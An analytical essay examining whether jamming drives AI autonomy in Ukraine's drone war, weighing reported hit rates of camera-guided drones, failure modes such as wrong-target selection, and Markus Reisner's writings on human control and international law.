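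Such claims could be true, but they are hard to check because a witness can't tell a drone that picked its own target from one whose pilot marked the target ten seconds earlier. The manufacturer also benefits from being first. Russian experts have made such claims before, and Samuel Bendett and David Kirichenko, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point in about early 2025, thought those claims probably referred to terminal guidance after a human had approved the strike. In April 2026, Oleksandr Vorobiov, an air defense officer in Ukraine's Third Army Corps, said in CSIS's *Adapting Under Fire* (2026) that people still made the decisions and should always have the last word. He was speaking about air defense, so this does not rule out experiments elsewhere.

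Of the drones in regular use, interceptors come closest to choosing their own targets. According to Tech Wars, their software locks onto a drone once it has identified it with enough certainty. The pilot normally then triggers the attack, but the interceptor starts it automatically if the link fails. A mistaken attack would usually destroy a drone rather than kill someone. In late 2026, fully independent selection of ground targets was still limited to unconfirmed trials and company plans.

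### Hit rates and who reported them

The most detailed figures come from Bondar's interviews. Ukrainian operators at the front told her that missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually have a success rate of only 10 to 15%, and that even highly skilled pilots reach only 30 to 50%. With camera guidance, the rate rises to around 70 to 80%. Interviewees from several military organizations and companies agreed on this.

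CSIS concludes that guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, starting from a success rate of 10 to 20%. That multiple is right only at the top of the starting range, since going from 15% to 75% would be a fivefold gain. The same guidance would not quite double the success rate of a skilled pilot who already hits 40% of the time. Novices therefore have the most to gain, and they can learn to use the automatic functions in less than a day. This helps an army that is short of pilots and is an advantage over fiber-optic cable.

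All of these figures are estimates from companies that sell guidance modules and from units that want the state to buy more of them. CSIS had no direct sponsor for the report, but it did not run its own trial.

It is also unclear whether the 70 to 80% covers all drones launched or only attacks in which the pilot managed to mark a target. The second count would leave out every drone that crashed or lost its link on the way. If half of all drones failed before a target was marked, a system that hits 75% of marked targets would hit with only 37.5% of the drones launched, which is no better than a good pilot.

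"Success" is also loosely defined. Operators told Bondar that the drones strike within a "reasonable impact radius." They will probably hit a tank, but not necessarily where its armor is thin, so it may take a second drone to destroy it. The Bumblebee that exploded against an outside wall could count as a hit or a miss.

Kirichenko gives similar numbers in War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, with accuracy rising from 30–50% to about 80%. These figures are very close to those for skilled pilots and guided drones in the CSIS report, so they may come from the same interviews and should not count as a second measurement.

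Other soldiers have had much worse results. Ukrainian troops who tested the HX-2, an AI-equipped drone from the German company Helsing, in 2025 reportedly found that many were not fit to fly or crashed soon after takeoff, and that few hit their targets. DW reports that Helsing, which supplies thousands of these drones to Ukraine with German government money, rejects this account. Some of the reported failures happened before the camera had any target to follow, so they are weak evidence about machine vision, though they do show that a finished weapon can perform much worse than its guidance software.

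Cheap guidance could pay for itself even if the published hit rates are far too high. The Fourth Law's module costs around $50 to $100. At $100, it adds a fifth to the price of a $500 drone, so it would have to raise the hit rate by a fifth, for example from 15% to 18%, to break even.

### Lost locks, bad pictures and wrong targets

Machine vision follows a pattern in an image, and it can lose that pattern when a truck disappears behind trees, turns so that it looks different, or stops beside another truck of the same color. The pilot can mark the target again only while the link works.

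The VGI-9 can supposedly strike vehicles moving at up to 80 km/h, and the ZIR kit can supposedly strike those moving at up to 64 km/h. But Bohdan, a Ukrainian pilot whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press in September 2025 that the technology was "still raw" and performed poorly against vehicles on uneven ground. His unit may have tested different products, or the advertised speeds may apply only on smooth ground.

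Fog, rain, snow, darkness and smoke all degrade the picture, and soldiers can make smoke themselves. Thermal cameras help at night but cost more. Many FPV drones still carry analog cameras, which are cheap and reliable but have poor resolution. In a wide-angle image 720 pixels across with a 90-degree view, a 7 m truck at 1 km is less than three pixels long. At 300 m it is about eight pixels long, which still gives the software little detail to work with.

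Better cameras and faster computers would help, but most of these drones fly only once, so the army loses the electronics with every attack. A $500 computer on a $500 drone would have to double the hit rate to break even. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* describes hardware as a main barrier to greater autonomy and full autonomy as well out of reach.

Camouflage and decoys such as inflatable tanks confuse recognition software as well as people. CSIS lists them among the software's main problems, but also says that AI can detect some that fool the human eye. The result depends on how the software was trained. Jules Hurst explains in the Modern War Institute collection that recognition is reliable only when conditions match those in training. He cites a Google program that could identify vehicles on the road but made startling errors when they were tipped over. Ukrainian engineers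 therefore have to keep retraining their software as Russian troops change their disguises.

Captured drones matter in this contest, as they do in Reisner's account of jamming. According to CSIS, an army can copy a captured drone's hardware within weeks, so Ukrainian companies encrypt the software, and the VGI-9 needs a PIN before each mission. Even with the code encrypted, a Russian unit that has a working drone could still learn which disguises fool it.

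The most serious failure is choosing the wrong target. The ZIR kit's list of recognizable objects includes civilian cars and minivans, which soldiers at the front also drive. Software can correctly label a minivan without identifying who is inside.

Even a low error rate can produce many mistakes where civilians are common. If a road carries 100 civilian vehicles and five military ones, software that labels 95% of each group correctly would flag about five of each as military, so about half of its targets would be wrong. The hit rates that units and companies gave CSIS do not measure this kind of error. A pilot who marks each target can catch some of these mistakes if the picture is clear enough and the link lasts long enough.

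## Does jamming push weapons toward autonomy?

The argument that jamming pushes weapons toward autonomy rests on the limits of the alternatives. A drone that needs a radio link fails when a jammer drowns out the signal. New frequencies and relays help only until the enemy adapts, and a fiber-optic cable avoids jamming but limits the drone's range to the length of cable it can carry. The remaining option is a drone that steers itself once the attack begins, because the jammer then has no link to cut. Reisner has stated parts of this argument, but no statement has turned up in which he draws the conclusion.

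### What Reisner says and what others infer

In 2023 Reisner described how jammed drones fail and how an army adapts to a new frequency. Applying the same point to relays is an inference. A relay is a second transmitter, often on another drone, that passes on the pilot's signal from closer to the target. Suppose a jammer sits beside a target 5.5 km from the pilot. When the attacking drone is 500 m from the target, it receives the jammer's signal 100 times more strongly than the pilot's. With a relay as powerful as the pilot's transmitter 1 km behind the drone, the jammer's signal is only four times stronger. But the enemy can restore the original ratio with a jammer 25 times as powerful, or shoot down the relay, so this advantage may not last either.

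Soldiers, manufacturers and analysts describe cables and camera guidance as ways around jamming. Reisner explained growing autonomy differently, at least before the invasion. In *Teilautonomisierte Kampfverbände* ("Partially autonomous combat units"), a research report for the Austrian army, Reisner (2021) argued that better sensors and faster processors make unmanned systems more autonomous by letting them work out where they are. He treated protected communication as a separate development and called for new transmission media or improvements to existing ones. In 2024 he again looked to better communication, hoping for a breakthrough in radio links with drones.

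At a conference in London in January 2020, Reisner heard the American general Theodore Martin warn, "If you emit, you can be hit." One lesson of the fighting in Ukraine since 2014 was that an enemy could use radio emissions to aim its weapons. Reisner concluded that armies should reduce and protect their emissions, but he did not argue that weapons should do without a link.

In two places, Reisner does explain why a machine has to take over from a person, and both times his reason is speed. In the 2021 report, he says that attacks on computer networks arrive so fast that only a highly autonomous defense can succeed. He makes a similar point about Aegis, the air defense system on American warships, in *Robotic Wars* (Reisner, 2017), the dissertation behind his 2018 book. Aegis has to respond to an incoming missile so quickly that the human operator mainly supervises.

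### What he meant by AI in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, Reisner told Ukrinform that Ukraine's "drone army" was the key to its success and that AI was a decisive factor in the war, but he did not mention jamming. He said drones were already operating in swarms and sharing data, and that "full autonomous interaction is only a matter of time." He said AI also helped process satellite and aerial images, which shortened the time between finding a target and striking it.

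A swarm is also an odd example of a weapon that escapes jamming, since drones that share data usually need radio links to each other. These links are harder to jam because they are short. If two drones are 100 m apart and an equally powerful jammer is 1 km away, each drone receives the other's signal 100 times more strongly than the jammer's. But a closer or stronger jammer could still disrupt the swarm, so Reisner was predicting a different kind of autonomy from that of a drone that finishes its attack without any link.

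When Reisner told ntv in June 2026 that AI was bringing an evolutionary step in war, he probably still meant AI for both drones and data analysis. The ntv summary does not define the term, but the keywords for Niemeyer's interview include "drones" and Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software. Four days later, Hunder (2026), in *Ukraine’s defence AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*, reported for Reuters that Ukraine was using AI to fly drones at targets, help plan operations and analyze data on Russian missile attacks. Reisner's example of strikes on Russian oil export facilities could involve several of these uses, from planning a route around air defenses to steering the drone at the end of its flight.

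Reisner's next major claim was about ground robots, which Ukraine used in Operation Vivaldi in September 2026, when it broke into the Russian lines near Lyman after months of stalemate. In *Das Patt in der Todeszone ist überwindbar* ("The stalemate in the death zone can be overcome"), Niemeyer (2026) interviewed him about why the robots had been so important. According to Knupfer (2026), in *Ukraine überrascht Russen mit Bodenrobotern*, drones had set armed robots down behind the front. In Heute's *Fläche so groß wie Wien! Ukraine drängt Russen zurück* (2026), Reisner also credits drones, electronic warfare and small assault teams.

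This partly supports Reisner's 2024 expectation that mastery of the electromagnetic field would be the equivalent of the tank. Ukraine did use electronic warfare to help its troops advance, as it had on the Dnipro in 2023. But the attack combined several methods, and these accounts show no sign of the new kind of radio link he had hoped for. Its gains were also limited: Ukraine cut Russian supply routes and, according to Heute's headline, pushed the Russians out of an area the size of Vienna (roughly 415 square kilometers), but Russia then set up a new defensive line. So Ukraine could overcome the stalemate locally, at least for a time. That is a large change from the picture Reisner gave in April, but well short of a collapse of the front.

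Robert Tollast, a land warfare expert, says in RUSI's *‘Robots don’t bleed’* that ground robots would probably struggle to hold territory, and compares them to tanks without infantry support. This is consistent with Reisner's account of how the attack succeeded, because robots can help to break a line even if people have to occupy the ground afterward.

Ground robots don't have to be autonomous either. Deccan Herald describes an attack by Ukraine's Khartia Corps on a building where Russian troops had put nets over every window to keep out exploding drones. The corps instead sent robots through a snowstorm at night, one carrying rockets and others carrying explosive charges, one of which weighed more than 500 pounds. The drivers sat in a city far from the front and controlled the robots through relays.

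Relays matter even more on the ground than in the air. Over smooth terrain, an antenna 2 m above the ground can reach a robot's antenna, half a meter up, from about 9 km away. A relay at 100 m altitude can reach it from about 44 km away. A robot that loses its link can also stop and wait for the signal to return, whereas a drone that stops steering soon crashes. Waiting is dangerous where enemy drones are watching, but jamming still makes it less urgent to automate a ground robot than an FPV drone. Operation Vivaldi may have involved more autonomous machines than the Khartia attack, but Reisner's emphasis on ground robots is not evidence that it did.

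### Why not just use a cable?

A fiber-optic cable already defeats jamming and keeps the pilot in control until impact. Russia turned to it first, whereas Ukraine was buying drones with AI features before many of its units had fiber-optic ones. The two armies faced the same problem but started with different solutions, so jamming alone can't determine which one an army chooses.

A fiber-optic cable protects a drone from jamming only over a limited range. An army can't run one to a refinery hundreds of kilometers away, and a drone chasing another aircraft through tight turns could easily snap its cable. A cable-guided drone also needs a pilot for the whole flight. Where these limits matter, onboard guidance is the more practical way around jamming.

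That is a good reply, but it changes the argument. Jamming explains why an army gives up an ordinary radio link, while range, agility and the supply of pilots help to explain why it sometimes replaces that link with a computer. Even at long range, a satellite link could keep a person in control if the army had access to the service and could afford a terminal for every drone. More plausibly, jamming makes autonomy worth having where the alternatives are poor, so the claim that it forces weapons to become autonomous is too strong.

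### Other reasons to automate

Ukraine also has reasons to automate that are unrelated to jamming, including its smaller population. According to eWeek's *Ukraine Expands Robot Warfare as It Battles Russia’s Manpower Advantage*, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that unmanned machines had carried out more than 22,000 missions from January to April. In April he announced that drones and robots had captured a Russian position without infantry. Reisner told Ukrinform in 2025 that Ukraine has to rely on asymmetric methods because Russia can mobilize so many more people, and that Ukraine's drones let soldiers fight from a safe distance.

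A shortage of infantry, however, is a reason for remote control as much as for autonomy. The Khartia robots replaced soldiers in the assault but still needed drivers. Autonomy helps more when the army is short of pilots, but how much it helps depends on which tasks the software takes over. A 20 km flight at 100 km/h lasts 12 minutes. If the pilot hands over control for the last kilometer, the software flies the drone for 36 seconds, or 5% of the flight. To save most of the pilot's time, the software would also have to fly the route and search for the target.

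Jamming near the target is a reason to automate the end of the attack, while a shortage of pilots is a reason to automate the whole flight. Both armies first put automatic steering into regular use at the end of the attack, which fits the jamming explanation better. But this was also the easiest part to build, and it can save pilots' time by reducing failed attacks and lets an army use less experienced pilots. The order of development therefore supports the jamming explanation but doesn't prove it.

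Jamming and distance have separate effects on long flights. A drone sent beyond the pilot's radio horizon needs a relay, a satellite link or the ability to fly by itself, even if nobody jams it. It could still navigate by GPS, but jamming makes it rely on a camera instead, comparing the ground below with stored images.

Speed is another reason to automate, and the one Reisner gave for Aegis. An interceptor flying at 300 km/h covers 170 to 250 m during the two- to three-second delay that CSIS reported for pilots' radio links. Onboard software can correct the course sooner, with or without jamming.

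Finally, large numbers of drones are difficult to control individually. In his 2021 report, Reisner described the goal of controlling several unmanned systems at once and expected further benefits from swarms. Mass production makes this more pressing, because a country can build drones faster than it can train people to fly them.

Some of these reasons also predate the jamming in Ukraine. Reisner's report describes the Harop, an Israeli drone that Azerbaijan used in 2016. It circles over an area, looks for a target and dives into it. An operator can also assign a target to such weapons over a data link. Azerbaijan used drones of this kind in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, when jamming favored it, since Turkish electronic warfare systems helped suppress Armenian air defenses. Reisner says these weapons are appealing because they are cheap, precise and hard to detect, and put no pilot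 at risk. He doesn't list resistance to jamming among their advantages.

### A slower change than expected

The analyst Olena Kryzhanivska found in November 2025 that drones with AI support were spreading more slowly than expected, two years after Reisner had described Russian jamming as severe. This suggests that jamming may not be such a strong incentive to adopt them.

Reports from 2026 of drones finishing attacks by themselves show that the change continued. By November, Fuchs was reporting on autonomous combat drones under a headline with the quote "We are at the turning point."

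This is consistent with Kryzhanivska's assessment, which judged the pace against earlier expectations. No 2026 figure was found to compare with 2024, when one in 200 drones had AI features, so it is unclear whether adoption has sped up since her assessment. Adoption may have been slow until late 2025 and much faster afterward.

The slow start is also weaker evidence against the argument than it first appears. An army can have a strong reason to want a technology before it works well enough, and cheap camera guidance was still unreliable. Fiber-optic cables also gave pilots another way past the jammers in the meantime. The delay counts against the idea that jamming quickly makes autonomy unavoidable, but jamming could still encourage engineers to work on it.

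A better test would compare different parts of the front. If jamming is a main cause, units that face more of it should use more self-steering drones than other units with similar numbers of pilots and similar targets. Armies have good reasons not to publish the data needed for this comparison.

### Following a target and choosing one

Jamming best justifies autonomy in a drone that follows a target a person has already chosen. It doesn't by itself explain why software should choose the target.

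In his 2021 report, Reisner divides decision-making into gathering information, analyzing it, deciding and acting, and measures a machine's autonomy by how many of these it does without a person. He also adopts three levels of human control from a study for the European Parliament. A human-controlled weapon can't attack without an operator's real-time command. A human-supervised weapon can select and attack targets without a command, but an operator watches and can override it. An autonomous weapon can search for, select and attack targets without real-time human control.

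Jamming affects the first two levels differently. With a human-controlled drone, the pilot has already made the decision by marking a target. If the drone then loses its link, it can continue that attack but is not authorized to pick a new target. With a supervised weapon, the operator needs the link to intervene. If a jammer cuts it, the weapon must either break off or continue unsupervised. If it continues choosing targets, it is autonomous from that moment, even if it was supervised at launch. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what it should do. Some interceptor drones already attack automatically if they lose the link after locking onto a target.

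Jamming can also create a reason to automate the choice of target if it reaches far enough from the target. A pilot can mark a target from outside the range of a portable jammer. But at 3 km, a 7 m truck would be less than one pixel long in the wide-angle image of a cheap camera, so if jamming reached that far, the pilot would lose the link before seeing anything to mark.

The army could still use a camera with a longer lens, bring in a relay or fly the drone on a fiber-optic cable. If the target were a fixed site, such as the oil export facilities in Reisner's example, planners could choose it before launch, and the drone would only have to find a known place. Software would have to choose the target during the flight only if the target could move, the pilot couldn't see it before losing contact, and the other ways of keeping a link had failed or cost too much. Even then, a commander could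 limit the drone to one type of vehicle in one area, though the software could still mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one.

### Human control and the law

Reisner has been writing about removing human operators from weapons since before he became known for his analyses of Ukraine. He had requested a reconnaissance drone as a commander in Bosnia and seen armed drones in use in Afghanistan. He also advised a German drone manufacturer, and in *Robotic Wars* he recalls long conversations with its engineers about the two-faced character of what they were building. He wrote that operators still controlled the use of such weapons but that scientists and engineers were already working on ways to remove them. He called this step decisive and said its possible consequences needed closer study. The work's conclusion includes recommendations under the heading "the need for regulation." A bookseller's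 description of the published version presents its central question as whether people want to let machines decide about life and death.

The dissertation opens with the American cruiser USS Vincennes shooting down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Reisner writes that the ship's Aegis combat system had wrongly classified the airliner as an Iranian fighter, and he uses the case to show how dependent people had become on partly autonomous systems. However, the US military's investigation found that Aegis had worked properly and that the crew had misinterpreted its data under stress. The captain also made the decision to fire. The case is therefore better evidence of how people who are short of time can misuse an automated system and make bad decisions than of a machine acting alone.

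In 2021, Reisner warned that unmanned systems could weaken the norms of international law and ethical principles, and said soldiers, especially officers and NCOs, had to be aware of this. He called for a critical look at fully autonomous weapons. But he thought it would be grossly negligent for Austria to ignore the technology, because that would leave its soldiers and population less well protected. He recommended research on reconnaissance, protection and supply, and wanted work on weapons to focus on stopping enemy drones. He left open whether Austria's other unmanned systems should carry weapons.

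In 2025, Reisner predicted that autonomous interaction between drones was only a matter of time, but he did not say whether he welcomed it. No statement on human control has been found from his June or September 2026 interviews. His main practical proposal in 2021 was to train soldiers to have a strong sense of responsibility. With a drone that loses its link, this training can help only before the pilot hands over control.
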